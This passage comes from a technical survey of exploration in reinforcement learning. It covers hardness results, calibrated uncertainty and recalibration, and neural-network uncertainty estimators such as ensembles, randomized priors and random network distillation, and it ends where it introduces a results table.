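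The agent can receive a reward of 1 only when it reaches w\* or runs out of time, after H = vʳ flips. If it has made l flips and its assignment differs from w\* in k variables, the probability of the reward is

(1 − (l + k) / (H + v))ʳ.

A correct flip raises l by 1 and lowers k by 1, so the probability stays the same along the best path. This formula therefore gives V\* in every state. The distance k is a linear function of w\*, so V\* is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w\*. Kane and colleagues use every product of up to r entries as a separate coordinate of θ, which makes V\* linear with at most 2vʳ features. Q\* is then linear too.

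An agent that fails to find w\* has almost no chance of a reward when time runs out, so it gets no useful hints from failure. If a fast learning algorithm could find a good policy, that policy would lead to w\* and solve the puzzle. An agent with unlimited computing time could solve the clauses directly. The task therefore needs few samples but a lot of computation.

The randomness of the reward is essential. If both transitions and rewards are deterministic, every return gives an exact linear equation for θ. Whenever the agent's prediction is wrong, this equation removes one of at most d unknown directions, so the agent makes at most d mistakes. With random rewards, the agent sees only zeros and ones, and it needs very many samples to distinguish a success probability close to zero from zero.

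Kane, Lovett and colleagues strengthened this result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), using a stronger assumption. This assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, holds that no randomised algorithm can solve puzzles of this kind in time less than exponential in the number of variables. They proved that, if it is true, the learning time for tasks with three actions must grow exponentially in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the 2022 construction, the rewards for running out of time begin to reveal information after a number of episodes only slightly larger than polynomial. The 2023 construction keeps those rewards exponentially rare by dividing each episode into rounds and forcing the agent to make flips in each. The best known algorithms take time exponential in min(d, √H), so the minimum learning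 time lies somewhere between these bounds.

### Exploration compared with prediction

A hardness proof for reinforcement learning may hold only because supervised learning is hard. Training even modest neural networks can be intractable in the worst case, yet it usually works in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked, in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, whether exploration remains hard when prediction is easy.

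They studied block MDPs, such as the robot with camera images and ten rooms. A function from a known class maps each image to its room, but the agent does not know which one. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of this class. In the matching prediction problem, regression, the learner sees images with labels that depend on the room and must predict the labels of new images. They proved that, for some families of block MDPs, finding policies that reach all the rooms takes more computation than regression, by a factor larger than any fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is hard when the noise is very high.

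A simplified version with two rooms and two steps shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Each image contains a random string of bits and one more bit. That bit combines a secret function of the string, the room number (0 or 1), and noise that flips it with probability 1/2 − δ. The image also contains an encrypted copy of the room number, so in principle the image determines the room.

In regression, the label gives the learner a hint about the room. The learner can use this hint to cancel the room number, which leaves a noisy value of the secret function. With δ = 0.01 and labels that are right 75% of the time, this value is wrong with probability 0.495. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only compare two images from the same episode, whose room numbers are related through its action. The comparison combines the noise in both images, and its result is wrong with probability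 0.4998. The agent's advantage over guessing is 25 times smaller than the regression learner's, and in general it shrinks as δ² instead of δ.

Golowich and colleagues also considered an agent that can call a perfect or nearly perfect regression routine whose running time doesn't count toward the agent's. Under another cryptographic assumption, such an agent still needs exponential time in some block MDPs, unless the routine's error is exponentially small. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over rooms, so the agent cannot create useful labels by trying two sequences and training a predictor to tell the results apart.

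The same paper lists cases in which regression is enough. One is a one-step task, where random actions already explore. Another is a block MDP whose rooms follow each other deterministically, where the agent can explore with fixed action sequences and use regression to discard the redundant ones. The last is learning from a data set that already covers what every policy would do, or with a known policy that explores well.

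### What the worst cases mean for ordinary tasks

Each of these lower bounds proves that no algorithm is efficient in every environment, but not that the hard environments are common. The hard examples contain logic puzzles, encrypted room numbers or huge sets of nearly perpendicular actions, which a warehouse robot is unlikely to encounter. The sizes are also extreme. The 2022 proof sets r = 8 to rule out even a running time proportional to d, and this turns a puzzle with 100 variables into a task with up to 2 × 10¹⁶ features. The 2023 bound is much stronger asymptotically, but for d = H = 10,000 its main factor is only e¹⁰, or about 22,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

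Kane and colleagues motivate their 2022 paper with the amount of computation used by systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that took 5,000 specialised chips 13 days to train, and ask whether so much computation is unavoidable. Their theorem shows that the linearity of Q\* and V\* cannot by itself guarantee fast learning, but it does not answer that question for board games. Designers have to find some further property of the task that guarantees fast learning, or rely on experiments.

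A better way of collecting data often helps most. Many robots train in simulators that can return to an earlier state, and a pretrained model may already behave enough like a good policy to shorten the search. Li examined which kinds of access help an agent that makes no assumption about its policy class. Such an agent can learn block MDPs if it can both return to states it has visited and start from states drawn from a distribution that covers the environment. The number of samples it needs depends on how well the starting states cover the states that a single action can lead to, and it does not need to know the class of functions that map images to rooms. Neither kind of access is enough alone, and returning to visited states is not enough even in an environment that a single distribution could cover.

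## What it means for uncertainty to be calibrated

The methods described so far work only if the agent's uncertainty matches its errors. Proofs guarantee this match for tables of counts and linear models but not for neural networks, so designers have to test a network's uncertainty and perhaps correct it. Researchers use "calibrated" for two properties. A model has predictive calibration if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. A set of plausible models is calibrated if it contains the true environment. Exploration also needs good joint predictions, which capture how several outcomes depend on one another. Predictive calibration does not guarantee either of the other two properties.

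### Predictions that come true as often as stated

A model has predictive calibration if events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. For a learned model T̂ of an MDP's transitions, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

P(S′ = s′ | T̂(s′ | S, A) = p) = p, for every next state s′ and every p from 0 to 1.

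A model is calibrated if, among all the times it gives s′ a probability of p, s′ follows in a fraction p of them. For a continuous quantity such as a robot's position, the usual condition is P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p, where F⁻¹(p) is the value that the model predicts S′ will stay below with probability p. *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (2024) applied this test to Llama 3 8B, a language model, and found its forecasts of a system's next states well calibrated.

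The condition for continuous quantities only has to hold on average. Suppose a robot spends half its time in corridors, where its 90% intervals always contain the true position, and half near stairs, where they contain it 80% of the time. Overall the intervals are right 90% of the time, but they are too narrow near the stairs, where a mistake is most dangerous. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, aim for a stricter property called distribution calibration, which requires that across all the occasions when the model issues the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. The robot fails this requirement if its forecasts for corridors and stairs differ.

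A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose a robot's grip works on 80% of boxes, always on dry ones and never on wet ones. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success for every box is calibrated but gives the robot no reason to pick one box over another. A model that uses wetness as an input and predicts 100% for dry boxes and 0% for wet ones is also calibrated, and it is sharper, meaning that its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

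Proper scoring rules measure both qualities. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The model that checks for water scores 0, and the one that always predicts 80% scores 0.16. A model that always predicts 90% scores 0.17, with 0.01 from calibration error, (0.9 − 0.8)², and 0.16 from lack of sharpness. Because the score adds the two together, a sharp but overconfident model can beat a vaguer, calibrated one. Malik and colleagues argue that a planning agent is much better off with the calibrated model.

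### Recalibration

A designer can correct a trained model's probabilities using data kept out of its training. In an example from Kuleshov and Deshpande, a network's 90% intervals contain only half the outcomes, while its 99% intervals contain 90% of them. Recalibration relabels the 99% intervals as 90% intervals. In general, it leaves the network unchanged and learns a function that turns each stated probability into the frequency observed in the held-out data.

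Malik and colleagues added recalibration to model-based reinforcement learning. After each round of acting, the agent splits all its data into a training set and a calibration set. It trains the model on the first and the recalibrator on the second, then plans with the recalibrated model.

They also tried recalibration on LinUCB, an optimistic bandit algorithm that assumes each arm's expected reward is a linear function of features of the current situation. The table gives the average total reward over ten trials.

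| Data set | LinUCB | LinUCB with recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic datasets, where the linear assumption holds and LinUCB's intervals should already be right. It helped on the real data, although the error margins overlap on Mushroom. Even the largest improvement, on Census, left the agent with only half the possible reward. Recalibration can correct a linear model's uncertainty estimates, but the model still can't fit nonlinear rewards.

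In a simulation of ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, recalibration cut combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. The uncalibrated planner wasted less but ran out of stock about twice as often. The best-known result is for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, which showed the clearest gain of the three control tasks Malik and colleagues tested. They reported near-optimal performance after about 180,000 steps and claimed that this took 50% fewer samples than the leading method of the time.

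### Where the model has to be calibrated

Malik and colleagues also proved that a policy has the same value under calibrated dynamics as under the true ones. The proof, in their appendix, assumes the model is calibrated on the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. This value is an average over those states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct value for any single state.

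This makes the theorem a weak argument for planning with calibrated models. A model could ignore the current state and action and always assign each next state a probability equal to its long-run frequency under the policy. It would be calibrated on that policy's data and give the policy the correct average value. But it would predict the same consequences for every action, so it couldn't help an agent choose between them. Conversely, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge, an uncalibrated model may work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

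Planning also changes the policy, which changes the states the agent visits. Suppose a robot's forward move succeeds 99% of the time on dry floor and 60% on wet floor, and the robot has spent 90% of its time on dry floor. A model that ignores the floor and always predicts a 95.1% chance of success is calibrated on these data. The planner then finds a shortcut that takes ten moves over wet floor. The model predicts a 60% chance that all ten moves succeed, but the true chance is 0.6%.

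If the robot survives the trip, the new data will show the error. Recalibrating after every round therefore helps. However, the calibration set combines data from all the earlier policies, and the agent needs a model that is calibrated for the next one. The same difficulty affects methods that guarantee coverage without assuming a particular distribution. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that their guarantees assume exchangeable data, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns generally breaks this assumption.

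### Later tests of recalibration

Bayesian optimisation is a simpler setting for testing whether recalibration helps an agent that chooses its own data. It looks for the lowest point of an unknown function in few trials, using a probabilistic model to choose each trial. This resembles a bandit problem with a continuous range of arms.

*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) recalibrates the model as results arrive, using a method designed for data that shift over time. On Ackley, a standard test function, the average minimum found over five runs improved from 9.9 to 8.3, but the standard errors were about 3.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

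*On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 1,000 runs for each of four kinds of model. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of all four, but generally did not reduce regret. For the best kind, Gaussian processes, average total regret rose from 6.8 to 8.9 after recalibration, though results varied widely between runs. Across all the models, those with better calibration tended to have lower regret. Within each kind of model, this correlation disappeared or, in one case, reversed, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more than its calibration.

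Foldager and colleagues attribute the difficulty to small samples. Each run had at most 100 data points, 90 of them chosen by the algorithm, and a recalibrator fitted to so few points is unreliable. The LinUCB tests, by contrast, used 2,000 examples. Recalibration therefore seems most likely to help when the model's uncertainty estimates are clearly inaccurate and the agent has plenty of relevant data.

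### Bounds that hold everywhere and at all times

Regret and safety proofs need more than predictions that are right on average. They assume a calibrated set of plausible models, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, define as follows. Let f(s, a) be the true average next state, μₙ(s, a) the agent's estimate of it after n episodes, and σₙ(s, a) the agent's epistemic uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

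|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a), for every s, a and n.

If the state has several components, the bound must hold for each one. The multiplier βₙ makes the intervals wide enough for all the bounds to hold at once. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs and the errors follow a normal distribution. Intervals of 1.96 standard deviations on either side have 95% coverage, so about 50 of the 1,000 will miss the true value. A margin of about 4.1 standard deviations is enough for all 1,000 to hold at once with 95% probability. The margin has to be wider still if the bounds must also hold after every later update.

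This condition concerns the average next state, so it leaves out aleatoric noise, whereas predictive calibration covers the whole distribution of outcomes. It must also hold near the stairs, however accurate the agent is in the corridors. But it doesn't penalise excessive width, so an agent that considers every outcome possible everywhere meets the condition but learns nothing from it.

Gaussian processes can satisfy the condition. They estimate the value at a new input from the data at similar inputs, and their uncertainty grows where there are few such data. The designer chooses the measure of similarity, called the kernel. If the true dynamics are smooth enough, as measured by the kernel, a suitable βₙ exists. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes the class of functions that meet this requirement as very rich. The designer still has to assume that the dynamics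 belong to this class, because observations at some inputs cannot rule out an abrupt change at others.

For neural networks, As and colleagues suggest recalibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also suggests it, and warns that without a calibrated model, epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. However, standard recalibration makes one-step predictions right on average over the held-out data, and doesn't establish a bound for every state and action, especially not for those the agent has never tried. A proof that assumes such a bound therefore does not automatically apply to a recalibrated network.

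### Two coins with the same forecast

An agent also cannot tell from predictive calibration what is worth learning about. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The right forecast for the first toss is 50% heads for both coins. Over two tosses, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 0.25 with the fair coin. With the trick coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 0.5, and the mixed sequences are impossible.

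Suppose an agent earns 1 for each head and can choose which coin to toss in each of ten rounds. If it tosses only the fair coin, its expected total is 5. If it tosses the trick coin first, it learns whether that coin has two heads or two tails. It can then keep tossing the trick coin if it has two heads and switch to the fair coin otherwise, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 7.25. An agent that knows only the single-toss forecasts has no reason to start with the trick coin, because those forecasts don't show that the uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric and the uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic.

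Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, measure the quality of joint predictions over τ outcomes by

d(τ) = E[ KL( P̄(Y₁, …, Y_τ), P̂(Y₁, …, Y_τ) ) ].

P̄ is the prediction from the exact posterior, P̂ is the agent's prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the Lai–Robbins bound. If the agent treats the trick coin as fair, d(1) is 0, a perfect score, but d(2) is ln 2, or about 0.69, and d(10) is about 6.2.

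Joint predictions can matter even when the agent makes only one decision. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally common types. One film suits the first type almost perfectly and the second not at all, and another film does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing an unknown viewer. Two milder films have a 62% chance each. If the service ranks the films individually, it recommends the two milder ones, and the chance that the viewer likes neither is over 10%. Almost every viewer would like one of the first two films.

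For bandits whose rewards are 0 or 1, Wen and colleagues proved that good joint predictions are enough for effective exploration. They used a version of Thompson sampling that draws τ imaginary results for every arm, infers payoff rates from them, and pulls the arm with the highest inferred rate. If the error d(τ), measured over results for all K arms, is always at most ε, then Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most

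√(½KT ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε))T.

The first term is the usual bound for exact Thompson sampling. The rest is a penalty in every round for using finitely many imaginary results and for errors in predicting them. To keep each part of the penalty at 0.1 per round with ten arms, τ must be at least 5,000 and ε at most 0.005. These requirements are very strict, but an agent may do well without meeting them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for reinforcement learning with many states.

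In experiments on simple artificial data, Osband and colleagues found that neural methods with nearly equal calibration errors, from 0.078 to 0.085, had losses of 0.95 to 1.38 when predicting ten outcomes jointly. When they used the methods for Thompson sampling, regret correlated strongly with this joint loss but not significantly with the loss on single predictions. Wang, Sun and Grosse had argued that joint scores add little in practice. Both may be right, because joint predictions differ from single ones only when one outcome carries information about another, and outcomes for unrelated inputs may carry almost none.

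An agent whose one-step predictions are calibrated can still misjudge its uncertainty many steps ahead. Suppose a robot's position error after one step has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the errors come from independent wheel slips, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 10 cm. If they come from a wrong estimate of the wheels' size, it is 100 cm. The one-step forecasts can be equally well calibrated in both cases. Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, explain that a model with calibrated one-step predictions still needs a sound way to carry its uncertainty forward. They instead correct each long-range prediction using past errors from situations with a similar starting state, current state and elapsed time. They report better results on several control tasks when a planner uses this method instead of an ensemble of networks.

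### Too sure and not sure enough

When an agent explores only for reward, underconfidence, as in UCB1's bonus, is safer than overconfidence because an underconfident agent keeps collecting the results that correct its error. Recalibration can do little for an overconfident agent that has given up on a good arm, because the held-out data contain hardly any pulls of that arm. But underconfidence requires extra samples. Doubling UCB1's margin, for example, roughly quadruples the number of times it may pull an inferior arm.

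Where mistakes can cause harm, both overconfidence and underconfidence can persist. Suppose a robot expects to stop 30 cm from the edge of a loading dock, and its designer allows a 1% risk of going over. If the stopping error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the risk is 6.7%. A robot that estimates the standard deviation as 10 cm calculates a risk of 0.13% and drives ahead. If the true standard deviation is 10 cm but the robot estimates 20 cm, the true risk is 0.13%, but the robot calculates 6.7% and stays back. It then gathers no data near the edge, so it will keep staying back unless it can learn about its brakes somewhere safer.

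An average calibration score can hide overconfidence near a safety limit. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time near the limit, where its 90% intervals always miss the outcome. If the intervals are calibrated everywhere else, they would still contain 89.1% of outcomes overall. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends comparing a model's uncertainty in unfamiliar but harmless states with its uncertainty just before a safety violation.

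## Estimating uncertainty with neural networks

An agent that keeps a table of visit counts can use them to estimate its uncertainty about each state. A neural network keeps no such counts, and its predictions don't indicate whether an input is unlike anything in its training data. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. This estimate should be high where data are missing, fall as data arrive, and exclude aleatoric noise. It must also take little compute, because the agent may need it at every one of a billion steps.

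### Gaussian processes as the reference case

If the designer has chosen the right kernel, Gaussian processes meet every requirement except cheapness. After measurements at a set of inputs X, the variance of the posterior at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + vI]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where k is the kernel, K holds the similarities among the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix and v is the variance of the noise. The measured values do not appear, so the uncertainty depends only on where the agent has looked.

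A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for inputs a distance d apart, where ℓ is the length scale. With this kernel, the standard deviation is 1 before any data. One measurement with a noise level of 0.1 reduces it to 0.10 at that input and 0.80 one length scale away, but leaves it at 1.00 three length scales away. A hundred measurements at the same input reduce it to 0.01 there but leave it at 0.80 one length scale away. With a noise level of 1, the agent needs a hundred measurements to reach 0.10 at the measured input. Noise therefore slows learning, but with enough measurements the standard deviation at that input still approaches zero.

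*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) explains that the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the work. A standard Gaussian process also has a fixed kernel, so it cannot learn which features of a camera image matter. Neural networks can learn these features, but unlike Gaussian processes, they have no formula for their uncertainty.

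### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. The designer trains one network, runs it many times on the same input with different units switched off, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate the network's uncertainty.

The spread of a dropout network's predictions does not necessarily shrink as it gets more data. Suppose one network estimates an arm's average reward from 10 pulls and another from 10,000 pulls with the same average. Unless the designer adjusts the dropout rate or the penalty on large weights to the amount of data, both networks learn the same weights and give the same spread.

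A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and the variance of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. The networks agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, because each generalises from its own starting point. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of ensembles to their simplicity and relative reliability. But each network must be trained and stored separately, and a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate. In the idealised case of infinitely wide networks, the variance among 11 members typically differs by about 45% from the variance among infinitely many. Even the variance of an infinite ensemble is generally not that of a Bayesian posterior.

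### Why the members need a fixed random part

Bootstrapped DQN applies the statistical bootstrap to the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action from the screen. Bootstrapped DQN has several output heads, each trained on a different random part of the agent's experience. The agent follows one head for a whole episode, just as posterior sampling acts on one sampled model of the environment.

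Like any use of the bootstrap, this method needs a source of prior uncertainty. If every reward so far has been zero, all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere. Random initial weights make the heads differ somewhat, but training does nothing to preserve those differences.

Randomized prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a fixed random network g to each ensemble member. The member predicts f(x) + g(x), and only f is trained. Where the agent has data, f learns to cancel g, so in the all-zero example it learns −g. Away from the data, training doesn't make f cancel g, and the prediction keeps g's random shape. Since every member has a different g, their predictions are similar on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. In linear models this can reproduce the posterior exactly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al.,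 2018) describes the extension to neural networks as an argument by analogy.

Epistemic neural networks generalise ensembles. The network receives a random index z along with the input, and each value of z gives one plausible function. In an ensemble, z picks a member. If the agent keeps z fixed across several inputs, it gets a joint prediction. In the Neural Testbed, better joint predictions correlated with lower regret.

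The random part g helps only if it varies enough. If g were a straight line, two clusters of data would determine it completely, so f could cancel it in the gap between them too. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the usual choice, a small random network, is nearly a straight line over the range they tested. An ensemble built on it was confident but wrong in the gaps between clusters, and so was a bootstrapped ensemble. They instead built g from a sum of random cosine waves, which approximates a draw from a Gaussian process and has a length scale the designer can set.

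They compared these estimators on eight standard regression data sets, sorting each by one input and holding out the middle third. The detection score is the probability that an estimator assigns more uncertainty to a badly predicted held-out point than to a familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The other columns give the correlation between uncertainty and error size.

| Estimator | Detection score | Correlation, real data | Correlation, synthetic data |
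|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Usual random network as g | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine waves, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine waves, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The cosine waves are best at recognising unfamiliar inputs. On real data, the plain ensemble is best at predicting how large its errors will be, though the correlation between its uncertainty and its errors is still low. This is probably because Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained f to cancel g without using the correct answers, so the resulting uncertainty cannot reflect how hard the function is to learn. An agent can explore using a signal that only detects unfamiliar inputs, but if it has to avoid large errors, it also needs to estimate their size.

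### Counting states that never repeat

A cheaper approach is to estimate how familiar a state is. In a game with millions of possible screens, a plain count is nearly always zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces it with a pseudo-count, which the agent derives from a model of how probable each screen is. Suppose the model gives a screen probability ρ, and ρ′ after seeing it once more. If these were ordinary frequencies, N visits out of n, they would equal N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

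N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If a probability model raises its estimate for a screen from 0.02 to 0.03 after seeing it once more, the screen's estimated visit count, N, is about 2, whereas a rise to only 0.0201 gives an N of about 196. The agent then adds a bonus that shrinks as N grows. A new screen can have a positive count if it resembles old ones, so the method depends on which screens the model treats as similar. The method is also hard to run across large numbers of parallel games, according to Burda and colleagues.

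Random network distillation (RND) needs no probability model. It uses a target network with fixed random weights and a predictor network trained to match the target's output on the states the agent visits. The exploration bonus is the predictor's squared error. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the predictor was trained mostly on zeros, with some examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit grew.

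Random network distillation worked well before anyone knew what its error measured. Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the average squared error over K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. One pair of networks can therefore replace the ensemble. The proof relies on the outputs being independent even though they share hidden layers. They are independent only because infinitely wide networks of this kind don't learn features, whereas practical networks do.

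*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND depends on how the designer initialises the target, and that its bonus fades once the predictor generalises well enough. Inputs on the wrong scale can also make a frozen target give almost the same output for every input. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a variant that samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

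### The noisy television

Many earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation. These errors are large where the agent lacks data, but also where the outcome is random. Burda and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that finds a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning its bonus and keeps watching. A fair coin causes the same problem, because even the best forecast, 0.5, gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen.

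An exploration bonus based on disagreement among the members of an ensemble can, in principle, avoid rewarding an agent for observing random noise. If each member estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from its own resample of n tosses, the variance among their estimates is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses. The members still predict individual tosses badly, but their estimates converge, so the bonus shrinks toward zero. Agents that explore with a learned world model rely on the same property. However, the members may need a great deal of data to agree about static, because every frame is different.

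Random network distillation (RND) removes randomness from the prediction task, since the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. Frames of static are still new observations, so they may keep producing a high exploration bonus until the predictor has learned to generalise across them. The bonus can also fade too early. If a lever gives a reward once in 1,000 pulls, the predictor may learn to match the target after a few dozen visits, long before the agent has useful evidence about the reward.

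### Uncertainty about value

RND and pseudo-counts measure how unfamiliar the current state is. An agent choosing between long-term plans needs to estimate its uncertainty about value, which also depends on what lies further along each path. In the earlier example of a well-known corridor with an unopened door, the RND error in the corridor is low, but the value of walking down it to open the door is still highly uncertain.

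O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, carry uncertainty backwards in the same way as value. For a policy π and step h of an episode, the equation is

u_h(s, a) = ν_h(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) × P̄(s′ | s, a) × u_{h+1}(s′, a′),

where P̄ is the average transition probability under the posterior and the sum runs over next states and actions. The local uncertainty ν is the posterior variance of the mean reward, plus a term for doubt about where the action leads. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that u is at least as large as the true posterior variance of the value, provided rewards are bounded and no state recurs within an episode. Any task with a finite horizon meets the second condition if each step has its own copy of every state.

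The equation adds variances, while ordinary bonuses add standard deviations. Suppose an agent can choose between one uncertain reward with variance σ² and a chain of H independent rewards, each with variance σ²/H. After n tries of each option, both totals have a variance of σ²/n, which is also the equation's result. Separate bonuses along the chain add up to σ√(H/n), which is √H times too large. For a chain of ten steps, the bonus is 3.2 times too large, and the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses matched. Osband and Van Roy found the same excess optimism across many states, whereas here it arises along a single path. Adding variances is correct only when the errors are independent. If one mistake affects every step, such as a robot's wrong estimate of its wheel size, the standard deviations do add up.

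An ensemble of value functions measures uncertainty about value directly, but it requires training many networks. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one learner and a fixed random network g. The method computes the rewards for which g would be the correct value function, g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), and the learner tries to recover g from them by ordinary value learning. It succeeds if the data follow the policy to the end. But if the policy takes an untried action at the third state, for example, the learner has only its initial guess there, and value learning passes the error back to the first two states. The squared difference between the learner's output and g is the uncertainty estimate. For infinitely wide networks, this estimate equals the variance of an ensemble. In grid-world tests where the agent had to decline tasks it could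 not do, the method performed as well as large ensembles.

Random priors can disturb value learning. If an ensemble member predicts f + g, where f is trained and g is a fixed random prior, then f learns from the reward r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a), which mixes the real reward with random noise. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore use separate networks to learn the value of the real reward, to cancel g, and to sum the uncancelled remainder over future steps. With a fixed policy on a simulated cart and pole, this made the uncertainty estimates a better guide to both unfamiliar states and value errors.

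### Whether a loss can teach uncertainty

It would be simpler to train a network to state its own epistemic uncertainty. In 2022, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman objected that minimising an ordinary loss cannot achieve this. Suppose a network outputs a distribution over a coin's chance of heads, p, and its loss is the squared error (p − y)², averaged over that distribution, where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average equals

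(mean of p − y)² + variance of p.

Any predicted uncertainty increases the loss, so training pushes the network's predicted uncertainty to zero, however few tosses are in the data. If the loss depends only on the predicted mean, the network can output any variance without changing the loss. In both cases, minimizing the loss does not train the network to output the correct variance.

Ensembles and randomized priors avoid this problem because no member has to output an uncertainty estimate. Each member minimises an ordinary loss, and the members' predictions spread out where the data don't determine them. But training therefore never checks this spread against the data. The spread depends on the random functions the designer chose, which is why changing a length scale from 0.25 to 0.5 changed the scores in the table above.

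Another response is to change what the loss measures. For instance, a loss on joint predictions rewards a network for distinguishing the fair coin from the trick coin in the earlier example. This requires training data with several outcomes that depend on the same unknown. VariBAD has such data because it trains on a whole history from each of many related tasks, but an agent learning a single task may not have it.

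### Results in games and simulated robots

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps, became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The best earlier methods that learned without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms. In 2018, Burda and colleagues' best random network distillation (RND) agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished it. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone, without the game's score, still found more than half the rooms. Most of these experiments used about two billion frames.

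*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several exploration bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow. The older pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames and matched the newer bonuses, although RND ran without some of the techniques that had originally helped it. Every method beat its published score, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger algorithm than those in the original papers. In 2020, Taiga and colleagues found that bonuses which helped on Montezuma's Revenge did not help across Atari games as a whole. In *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2021) offer the explanation that novelty bonuses help when rewards are rare but can distract the agent from its objective in ordinary tasks.

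Using uncertainty about value gave broader gains. O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced epsilon-greedy exploration in DQN with a form of Thompson sampling based on their uncertainty Bellman equation, which improved performance on 51 of 57 Atari games.

How an agent uses an uncertainty estimate can matter as much as the estimate itself. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026) present ADEU, which adds random noise to the agent's usual action instead of using a bonus. The noise grows with the agent's uncertainty about the current state, so a walking robot can repeat the steps it has mastered and experiment only where it is uncertain. They tested ADEU on six simulated robots with TD3, a standard algorithm that adds constant noise to its actions. The table gives average rewards over 15 runs. "Value spread" is the standard deviation among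 several value estimates. ADEU uses it to set the noise, while the optimistic agent adds it to each action's value.

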